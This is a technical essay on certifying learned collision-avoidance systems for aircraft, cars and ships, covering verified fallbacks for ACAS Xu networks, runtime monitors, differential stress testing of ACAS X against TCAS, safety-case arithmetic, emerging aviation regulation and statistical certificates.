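A fallback is most useful when engineers know exactly where the learned part is unreliable. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposed a fallback design for networks that imitate the ACAS Xu table. The system uses the network where software has verified that the network agrees with the table, and uses the table everywhere else.

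Christensen and colleagues describe how that design marks the regions. The values at which the table stores its scores divide the possible situations into boxes. For each box, verification tools work out every advisory the network could give within it and compare these with the table's advisories. A fast tool, DeepPoly, first calculates bounds on the network's output, which settle many boxes. Two slower solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then examine the undecided ones. If none of the tools can confirm a box, its table entries go into a store called the safety net. In flight, the system uses the table's answer if the current situation lies in a stored box, and otherwise runs the network.

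The network may still be right in an unconfirmed box, since a solver can fail to find a proof. The design treats every unconfirmed box as if the network were wrong there, which uses some extra memory but is safe. In the two best configurations, the networks matched the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. The stored table entries took up 162 and 39 kilobytes, compared with 122 and 218 megabytes for the networks.

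This check covered 304,000 boxes, but only for aircraft already at the same altitude, with the ownship flying at 438 feet per second and the intruder at 414. Christensen and colleagues built a newer version for two simplified systems related to ACAS X and checked it at every point on each system's grid. Their networks matched at least 97% of the table entries. With the stored corrections included, the systems were nearly 1,000 times smaller than the original table for turns and more than ten times smaller for climbs and descents. However, their check covered only the grid points, while the box method also covers the space between them. An aircraft in flight is nearly always between grid points, so the newer guarantee applies directly only if the system rounds its inputs to the grid.

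Both versions guarantee that the system does what the table would do, which helps only if the table is right. A safety net would remove the tail chase that Bak and Tran found if it came from an error in copying the table, but not if it came from the table itself.

Ship policies have no reference table to fall back on. The researchers who trained one such policy on its failures suggest adding a separate controller with proven behaviour, which would step in whenever the policy proposes a manoeuvre that breaks the rules. They warn that such a controller can easily become too cautious. It also has to take over while an escape is still possible.

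### Restricting the operating conditions

Engineers can leave the system unchanged and forbid its use in conditions where it fails. This requires no retraining, and existing test results remain valid inside the new limits. However, the operator gives up some flights or voyages, so a restriction makes most sense when a small share of operations accounts for a large share of the failures.

The restriction has to concern something the operator controls or can at least observe in time. An operator can set a minimum speed for its own aircraft or keep a drone on the ground in fog, but it can't set an intruder's speed. The minimum speed for its own aircraft that would exclude every failure Bak and Tran found is too high for most aircraft. Restricting use to airspace where all traffic is slow might be more practical, but the tester would have to search again under that limit, because the slow-intruder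 failure involved an aircraft flying at only 390 feet per second.

### Warning from the effort of staying safe

A monitor leaves the policy unchanged and raises an alarm in time for a pilot, an emergency brake or a fallback to act. Most monitors use geometry, such as the predicted gap between two vehicles or the time until they collide. In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) tested a signal that measures how hard the controller has to work to stay safe.

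Their controller is not learned. Twenty times a second, it plans about one second ahead by solving an optimisation problem: keep to the desired speed and lane at the lowest cost, while staying at least 0.6 metres from the centre of every other car. The solution comes with a number for each safety constraint, called a multiplier, which measures how much cheaper the plan would be if that constraint were slightly looser. In the simplest case, a car driving straight at an obstacle, the multiplier is

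$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; a_{\text{nom}} - \frac{2}{\Delta t^2}\big[\gamma(d - d_{\min}) - v\,\Delta t\big]\right)$$

Here $a_{\text{nom}}$ is the acceleration the car would otherwise have, $d - d_{\min}$ is the distance left before the limit, $v$ is the speed, $\Delta t$ is the time step and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the car may use up that distance. With the study's values of $\Delta t = 0.05$ seconds and $\gamma = 0.35$, a car that would otherwise hold its speed and has 0.4 metres left gets a multiplier of 0 at 2 metres per second and 8 at 3 metres per second, so it has to brake only at the higher speed. The monitor adds up the multipliers for all the other cars over the planned second, giving later moments less weight.

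The researchers compared this constraint pressure with 15 geometric detectors in simulated traffic with six crossing cars. They set the alarm thresholds on 500 scenarios, allowing false alarms in up to 10% of the harmless ones, before looking at the 2,000 test scenarios. In 309 of the test scenarios, the car collided although braking at the start could have prevented it. An alarm counted as timely if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment when braking could still prevent the collision.

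| | Geometric alarm in time | No geometric alarm in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Pressure alarm in time** | 128 | 85 |
| **No pressure alarm in time** | 18 | 78 |

Constraint pressure therefore gave the only timely warning in 85 of the 2,000 scenarios. When the researchers reran those 85 with full braking from the moment of the alarm, 82 ended without a collision. They did not try braking at moments chosen without the alarm, and doing so might have prevented many of the same collisions.

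In a further experiment with six pairs of runs, another car cut in along exactly the same path, once with the neighbouring lane open and once with it blocked. The pressure stayed at zero every time the lane was open and set off the alarm every time it was blocked. The signal worked less well for fast threats. At a simulated intersection, it gave no advance warning when the crossing car exceeded about 2 metres per second, although the geometric detectors still warned about four seconds ahead. The tests were also limited to one-tenth-scale cars and traffic that never changed speed or direction.

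False alarms would be a larger problem in service than in these deliberately dangerous scenarios. If one encounter in 1,000 would end in a preventable collision, a monitor that catches 69% of these collisions and gives false alarms in 10% of the other encounters would produce about 145 false alarms for every correct one, which would make it hard to justify braking automatically at every alarm.

A trained network does not solve a constrained optimisation problem while it operates, so it has no multipliers to monitor. Engineers could run an optimising planner alongside it and monitor the planner's multipliers, but these would reflect the difficulty of the planner's own plan, which may differ from the network's manoeuvre.

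### Searching for failures in only one version

After any of these changes, the tester needs to check whether the new version fails where the old one was safe. Software engineers call this regression testing. Replaying old failures on the new version only shows whether the known problems are fixed. Random encounters can reveal new problems, but slowly, because a useful encounter has to be safe for the old version and a failure for the new one.

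Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues adapted the search for likely failures to this task in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. They ran two copies of the simulator side by side, one with the system under test and the other with a baseline. Each second, the search gave both copies the same random seed. The aircraft in both copies flew identically until the two systems gave different advice. After that, the aircraft reached different positions, and the same seed could produce different disturbances.

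Over a complete run, the reward adds up to

$$R_E(F_1 - F_2) - d_1(1-F_1) + d_2(1-F_2) + \sum_t \big(\log p_{1,t} + \log p_{2,t}\big)$$

where $F$ is 1 if the run ends in an NMAC and 0 otherwise, $d$ is the miss distance, $p$ is the probability density of the disturbances, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the system under test and the baseline. Four invented runs with a bonus $R_E$ of 10,000 and distances in feet show how this works:

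| System under test | Baseline | Sum of logarithms | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC | misses by 800 ft | −30 | 10,770 |
| misses by 600 ft | misses by 3,000 ft | −20 | 2,380 |
| NMAC | NMAC | −20 | −20 |
| misses by 800 ft | NMAC | −30 | −10,830 |

As in an ordinary search, the bonus has to be large. With a bonus of zero, the second run would outscore the first even though neither system fails in the second. The baseline's miss distance also still matters after the search finds a failure. Another 100 feet of separation in the baseline run counts as much as making the disturbances about $10^{43}$ times more probable. The search may therefore select a failure that shows a clear difference between the systems over a more likely failure that shows a smaller one.

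### ACAS X against TCAS

Lee and colleagues used the method to look for encounters in which ACAS Xa version 0.10.3 fails and TCAS does not. They added a penalty for pilots accelerating hard against an advisory, because the developers already knew about failures of that kind. They searched from 2,700 starting positions, with 3,000 paired runs for each, and kept the ten highest-scoring paths from every search. Each search took three hours on one processor, twice as long as an ordinary search, and together they took about 11 months of processor time.

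Of the 27,000 paths the search kept, 28 contained a near mid-air collision, and these came from 10 starting positions. Adaptive Stress Testing also reports the reverse search, with TCAS as the system under test and ACAS X as the baseline. That search found 39 failing paths from 22 of another 2,700 starting positions.

Like the find rates of the ordinary searches, these counts are not failure rates, because the search started from dangerous positions and steered the aircraft towards an NMAC. The paths are also not independent, since up to ten can come from one starting position and differ only slightly. TCAS looks 39% worse when counted by paths and 120% worse when counted by starting positions. If both searches were equally likely to succeed, a gap at least as wide as 10 to 22 starting positions would occur by chance about one time in 20. The result agrees with the random simulations in which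 ACAS X had fewer NMACs, but it is weak evidence for the size of the difference.

The individual encounters are more useful to a designer. Several ACAS X failures involved aircraft climbing or descending very fast, and in some of these TCAS avoided the NMAC by alerting earlier. ACAS X tends to wait longer, which helps it avoid needless alerts, so these failures result from the same tuning that halved the number of alerts. In one case, the advice was also a problem. Two aircraft were converging vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second, when ACAS X advised both to level off. They crossed in altitude before the pilots could comply. ACAS X then strengthened its advice in the original direction, which brought them back together. In the same encounter, TCAS gave no advisory and the aircraft passed safely.

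The TCAS failures more often involved advice that changed direction. In one, the aircraft approached almost head-on and crossed in altitude three times, because each response began only after the situation had reversed. ACAS X resolved the same encounter by advising both crews slightly earlier, without changing the advice afterward.

To estimate a change in the failure rate, the tester has to return to random encounters, and it again helps to run both versions on the same ones. Suppose the old version fails in 200 of a million encounters and the new one in 190, with 180 failures in common. If each version ran on a separate set of encounters, the difference of 10 would have a standard error of about 20 and could easily be due to chance. If both ran on the same set, only the 30 encounters with different outcomes would add uncertainty, and the standard error would fall to about 5.5. The improvement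 would still not be certain, but confirming it would take far fewer additional runs than with separate sets.

A differential search can miss failures that both systems share, because it is not rewarded for finding them. For example, the developers of TCAS and ACAS X were both working on a deadlock among three aircraft, which the search could miss for as long as both systems had it. The tester therefore also has to search the new version on its own.

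## Using the results in a safety case

A regulator cannot judge from test results alone whether a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a safety case, the developer connects the results to that decision by stating a claim about the use, dividing it into smaller claims, and giving the evidence and assumptions behind each one.

### One claim from top to bottom

Suppose a company wants to fly unmanned cargo aircraft along a rural corridor. A camera finds other aircraft, and a trained neural network chooses the avoidance manoeuvres. All the numbers in this example are invented.

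The company claims that its aircraft will have at most one NMAC per million flight hours. The claim applies only in daylight, with a reported visibility of at least 8 kilometres and closing speeds of up to 200 metres per second.

Stress tests have shown that the policy fails when the camera detects an intruder too late. At the highest closing speed, the edge of this failure region is at a detection range of 2,600 metres. The company adds a margin of 400 metres and counts every detection below 3,000 metres as a failure. The detection range depends on haze and on the intruder, so the company can't order its own aircraft to stay out of this region. It can only decide when to fly, so it needs evidence that the visibility limit keeps detection ranges above 3,000 metres.

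Radar records suggest that an aircraft in the corridor will have one encounter every 500 hours, or 2,000 in a million hours. To have at most one NMAC in that time, the system may fail in no more than 0.05% of encounters. Failures can come from late detection or from a bad decision after timely detection:

$$P_{\text{fail}} \le P(\text{late detection}) + P(\text{NMAC} \mid \text{timely detection})$$

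For the second term, the company simulates 20,000 random encounters with timely detection and sees no NMAC. This puts the term below 0.015% with 95% confidence and leaves 0.035% for late detection. For the first term, a test aircraft approaches 400 times with visibility close to the 8-kilometre limit, and the camera detects it in time on every approach. This only shows that detection is late in less than 0.75% of encounters, a bound about 21 times the 0.035% allowed. The company would need about 8,600 approaches without a late detection to reach 0.035%, so it can't yet support its claim, even though it has seen no failures inside the operating conditions.

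### Building the argument from components

A developer who finishes a vehicle and then tries to measure its failure rate by driving needs a large fleet and many years. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) call this problem the approval trap in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. They describe the framework behind the approval of BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. The framework relies on backup components, which developers test separately before combining the results.

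In their simplified example, a car has a camera, a laser scanner and a radar, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. Werling and colleagues estimate the failure probabilities as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, so that a sensor with no recorded failure doesn't get a probability of zero. If the sensors fail independently, the car fails to brake with probability

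$$p = p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 0.000011$$

It would take about 100,000 successful stops, 100 times as much data, to reach the same estimate by testing the complete car.

The cargo company could do the same by adding a radar. If the radar also finds the test aircraft in time on all 400 approaches, and the two sensors fail independently, both are late in at most 0.75% × 0.75% = 0.0056% of encounters. The total is then about 0.021%, or one NMAC in 2.4 million flight hours, which satisfies the claim. But each of the three limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the company can be only 85% confident that all three hold.

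The estimate also depends mostly on the assumption of independence. Suppose that in one encounter in 1,000 the intruder is a small glider against a bright cloud, and both sensors detect it too late. The true rate would then be about 2.4 NMACs per million hours, more than twice the limit. Even if the 400 approaches were a random sample of real traffic, there would be a 67% chance that none involved such a glider. If the company used the same metal aircraft every time, the tests could not have included one.

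The other evidence in the case has gaps too:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Search for failures | Which kinds of failure to exclude or fix | How often they occur, and whether others exist |
| Boundary tests | The 3,000-metre limit | Narrow failure regions between tests |
| Exhaustive check of the network | No unsafe manoeuvre in the range checked | Sensor errors and movements outside the model |
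| Random simulations | The failure rate after timely detection | Traffic that the encounter model leaves out |
| Flight tests | Sensor performance and realism of the simulator | Rare failures and real near collisions |
| Monitoring in service | Whether the assumptions still hold | Safety before enough flights have taken place |

The safety case should state its assumptions because the claim can become false if any of them stops holding. The company assumes that the visibility reported at an airfield holds along the whole corridor, that its staff keep aircraft on the ground when visibility drops below 8 kilometres, and that the aircraft carry the software version that the company tested. It also assumes that encounters remain as common as they were in the radar records. If a flying club opens nearby and encounters become five times as common, the calculated rate rises to about two NMACs per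 million hours, even though the aircraft have not changed.

### How regulators approved ACAS X

ACAS X is an example of a successful safety argument for a system whose decisions come from optimisation. Katz and colleagues describe how approval began with two standards organisations, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, whose committees include regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and pilots' and controllers' unions. During 15 months of tuning, the designers alternated between evaluating the system and adjusting it, and regularly showed the committees the latest safety and alert figures. The committees also discussed the results of independent evaluations by other groups.

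Once the committees agreed, the two organisations published minimum operational performance standards. These specify what the system must achieve and how to test it, and they include the logic, written in the programming language Julia. Every manufacturer therefore starts from the same logic, so the committees can examine evidence about its decisions once. Each manufacturer then has to show that its equipment reproduces that logic.

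The US regulator, the FAA, turned the standard for ACAS Xa into a technical standard order, TSO-C219, which sets the requirements that manufacturers' equipment must meet. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues equivalent orders. A manufacturer then needs separate approval to install the equipment on each type of aircraft, because a unit that passes bench tests may still be installed with a badly placed antenna or an unclear display.

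Approval also covers the people who use the system. Pilots must follow its advisories even when a controller has told them to do something else, and a controller must stop giving separation instructions to an aircraft once its crew reports responding to an advisory. The 2002 Überlingen collision happened after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of its advisory to climb. A risk ratio that assumes crews obey their advisories is good evidence only if training and procedures make them likely to do so.

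Monitoring continues after approval. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues an advisory, it broadcasts details of the advisory and the intruder, and regulators, airlines and researchers collect these messages. Katz and colleagues report that monitoring TCAS helped the ACAS X developers greatly reduce unwanted alerts. Missed alerts produce no such messages, so analysts have to find those encounters in radar or position data.

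A company with its own neural network could take many of the same steps, but it might not want to publish the network for competitors and outside evaluators to run. Publication would also help reviewers less than it did with ACAS X, because engineers can trace the entries in ACAS X's tables back to stated costs and probabilities. Katz and colleagues expect neural networks to need new certification processes that give more consideration to the surrounding system.

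### An average or a ban on induced collisions

Regulators and developers also have to agree on what counts as safe enough. According to Katz and colleagues, the risk ratio is an internationally accepted safety metric. It counts every NMAC equally, whether the system failed to prevent it or caused it. The framework used at BMW also aims for an overall improvement, which Werling and colleagues call a positive risk balance.

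The objection is that a system can do well on average and still endanger people who would otherwise have been safe. In the tail chase that Bak and Tran found, for example, the networks turned an aircraft into the path of another that would have missed it by more than 4,000 feet. Pilots who obey an advisory give up some of their own judgement in exchange for protection. If they learn that the advice can cause a collision, they may stop following it, and the system will then prevent fewer collisions. A ban on such induced collisions would also be harder to satisfy by choosing a favourable mix of test encounters, because one realistic counterexample would be enough to reject the system.

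A strict ban on induced collisions could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Suppose that 1,000 of a million encounters would end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) without any system. A cautious system leaves 300 of them unresolved and causes no new ones. A second system leaves 40 unresolved and causes 10. The ban would rule out the second system, although it results in 250 fewer NMACs. Some induced collisions may also be unavoidable in any useful system, since an intruder can always turn towards the ownship just after the ownship has begun a sensible manoeuvre.

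A ban on induced NMACs is also hard to test. A million simulated encounters without one would not rule out a rate of three in a million, and an exhaustive check covers only the movements and sensor errors in its model. The definition also includes cases where the system barely changes the danger, such as when two aircraft would have passed 510 feet apart and it brings them to 490.

These problems are reasons not to impose an absolute ban, but they don't justify relying on the average alone. A regulator could limit the total risk, set a much lower limit for induced NMACs, and require an explanation of every kind the search finds. The developer would then have to fix the tail chase or exclude it from the operating conditions, even if it added little to the average.

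### Rules for learned systems in 2026

In aviation, most of the material written specifically for machine learning is still guidance or a proposal. EASA has gone furthest in developing such material. Its concept paper of March 2024 (Issue 02) covers machine learning that assists people or works with them under their supervision. EASA states there that the paper is not definitive guidance. But EASA reports that it already applies parts of the paper to individual products through special conditions, which are binding requirements written for one certification project.

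The proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, extends Issue 02 to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation in which the human is remote or absent. Both additions matter for drones that choose their own avoidance manoeuvres.

EASA is also preparing formal rules. In November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes this as the first of two stages, with three months for comments. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02, which does not cover reinforcement learning. That may matter less if the final rules avoid naming techniques, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of technology.

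The clearest official text on testing at the edges of the operating conditions is a list of questions that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. EASA suggests asking a developer where the boundaries of the intended use lie, what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". It also suggests asking how the operator will notice unexpected behaviour or a change in the data after approval. The list doesn't specify how precisely a tester should locate a boundary or how many tests are enough.

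Developers also need to translate the aircraft's operating conditions into conditions for the learned component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on this step. In the cargo example, developers have to express "visibility of at least 8 kilometres" as properties of the images the network receives. If the camera spreads a 60-degree view over 4,000 pixels, an aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan at 3,000 metres is about 13 pixels wide. The test images therefore have to include aircraft of that size, at the lowest contrast that 8 kilometres of visibility allows.

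EASA's September paper also affects the testing software. An organisation may not need to qualify an AI-based tool if it fully and independently verifies the tool's output. If it relies on unverified output for safety, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Either case could apply to a neural network that searches for collisions. An engineer can verify a collision it finds by replaying the run, but replay can't show that the system is safe when the search finds no collisions.

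SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint group to write an industry standard for machine learning in aviation (SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324). Issue 02 lists the standard as work in progress. An authority can accept such a standard as a way to meet binding requirements, though the standard itself is not binding. The FAA set out its approach in a 2024 roadmap, which is not a regulation either. The roadmap separates learned systems, which stay fixed after training, from learning systems, which keep changing in service, and favours starting with lower-risk uses.

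Drone operators in Europe who need a specific authorisation must submit a risk assessment. One accepted method limits the risk ratio of detect-and-avoid systems to 0.66, 0.33 or 0.1, depending on the risk of meeting other aircraft. A system that prevents only about a third of near collisions can therefore meet the least strict limit.

Rules for autonomous ships are at an earlier stage. The International Maritime Organization plans a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships, followed by a mandatory one that takes effect in 2032. Drafts of the code have included an operational envelope and a fallback for a ship that leaves it. A developer could use boundary tests to set that envelope, but the existing collision regulations apply whatever software steers the ship.

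Road standards don't clearly explain how to set a risk limit for a learned perception system, a gap that testers of these systems in aircraft will recognise. Werling and colleagues explain that ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, calls for engineers to resolve every error they find. That doesn't work for a perception system, which can improve but will never locate every pedestrian within 50 metres to the nearest metre. ISO 21448 covers such limitations and suggests dividing an overall risk limit among the components, but is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800, the newer document on AI, is written as if this division has already been made.

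### A proposal for statistical certificates

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a way to turn a risk limit into a test that a learned system passes or fails. Under the proposal, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and the range of input variations $\varepsilon$ that the certificate will cover. The developer then has to show statistically that the system's failure probability stays below $\delta$ within that range.

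The method, RoMA, makes many slightly altered copies of one input, such as an image of a pedestrian. For each copy, it records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a score would be high enough to count as a failure. If they don't, it first tries to transform them mathematically so that they do. An extended version, gRoMA, repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

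The bell curve lets RoMA estimate a failure probability even when no test has failed. For example, if the wrong-answer scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a limit of 0.50 is six standard deviations above the average, and the curve gives a probability of about one in a billion for a score above that limit. But 1,000 altered copies would normally include scores only up to about three standard deviations above the average, so they can't show whether the curve is accurate at six. If a particular pattern of glare makes the network fail suddenly, the other scores may not reflect it. Levy and Perl acknowledge that RoMA could miss a narrow failure region like this and certify an unsafe system.

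The margin in gRoMA creates a different difficulty. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. To keep the error below $t$ with a probability of $1-\alpha$, the developer needs about

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

images. Levy and Perl use a limit of one in a billion and a confidence of 99% as an example. A margin that small takes about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ images, which would keep a computer busy for more than 70,000 years at a million images per second. Counting failures directly would take about 4.6 billion images if none occurred. Levy and Perl describe the inequality as conservative, but at this level it makes the certificate unobtainable.

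The proposal's example is an automatic emergency braking system, presented as a proof of concept without measured results. It compares two different quantities: a limit of one failure in a billion per hour of operation, and gRoMA's estimate of the probability of misclassifying an altered image. A camera that takes 10 images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and a single misclassified image may or may not stop the car from braking. Converting one figure into the other requires a model of the whole encounter.

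The best evidence for RoMA comes from a comparison with exact calculations on small networks, including those for ACAS Xu. Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. If 1% means one percentage point, RoMA is accurate enough to distinguish a network that fails in 5% of variations from one that fails in 10%, but far too coarse to show that a network meets a limit of one failure in a billion.

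The first stage of the proposal is useful even without RoMA. If an authority publishes the limit and the operating range before the tests, a developer can't adjust them to fit the results, and another laboratory can repeat the tests. Levy and Perl would also require a new certificate after every material update to the system, or if the conditions of use change.

### A collision with the avoidance system switched off

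A safety case can also fail by leaving out how people use the system, even if it describes the system itself correctly. On 7 August 2024, a 16-foot autonomous vessel hit a 27-foot rowing boat on the Patapsco River in Baltimore. The rower jumped into the water just before the impact, and the rowing boat was a total loss. Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull* reports the US Coast Guard's January 2026 findings. The vessel was undergoing a test that required its anti-collision system to be off, while a reduced crew watched from a separate boat nearby. The Coast Guard identified five contributing factors.

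Stress testing the avoidance system could not have prevented this collision, because the system was not choosing the manoeuvres. Protection had to come from the crew on the other boat. A safety case for the test would therefore need its own claims that the crew can see all approaching traffic, that someone is always watching, and that they can stop the vessel in time. It can't rely much on a rower in a scull to keep clear, since the rower faces backwards.

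A tester can check these claims in the same way as a detection range. Suppose the two boats close at 12 metres per second, and an observer who is watching constantly needs 10 seconds to react and stop the vessel. The observer has to notice the rower while the boats are at least 120 metres apart. If a reduced crew leaves the observer reading instruments as well, and looking up only every 20 seconds, that distance grows to 360 metres. The operator can then add a second observer, slow the vessel down or test on water closed to other boats.

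Even short periods without the system can raise the overall risk substantially. If the system has a risk ratio of 2%, switching it off makes a collision 50 times as likely in the same traffic. Switching it off for 1% of the operating time therefore raises the average risk by about half, and about a third of all expected collisions then occur during that 1%.
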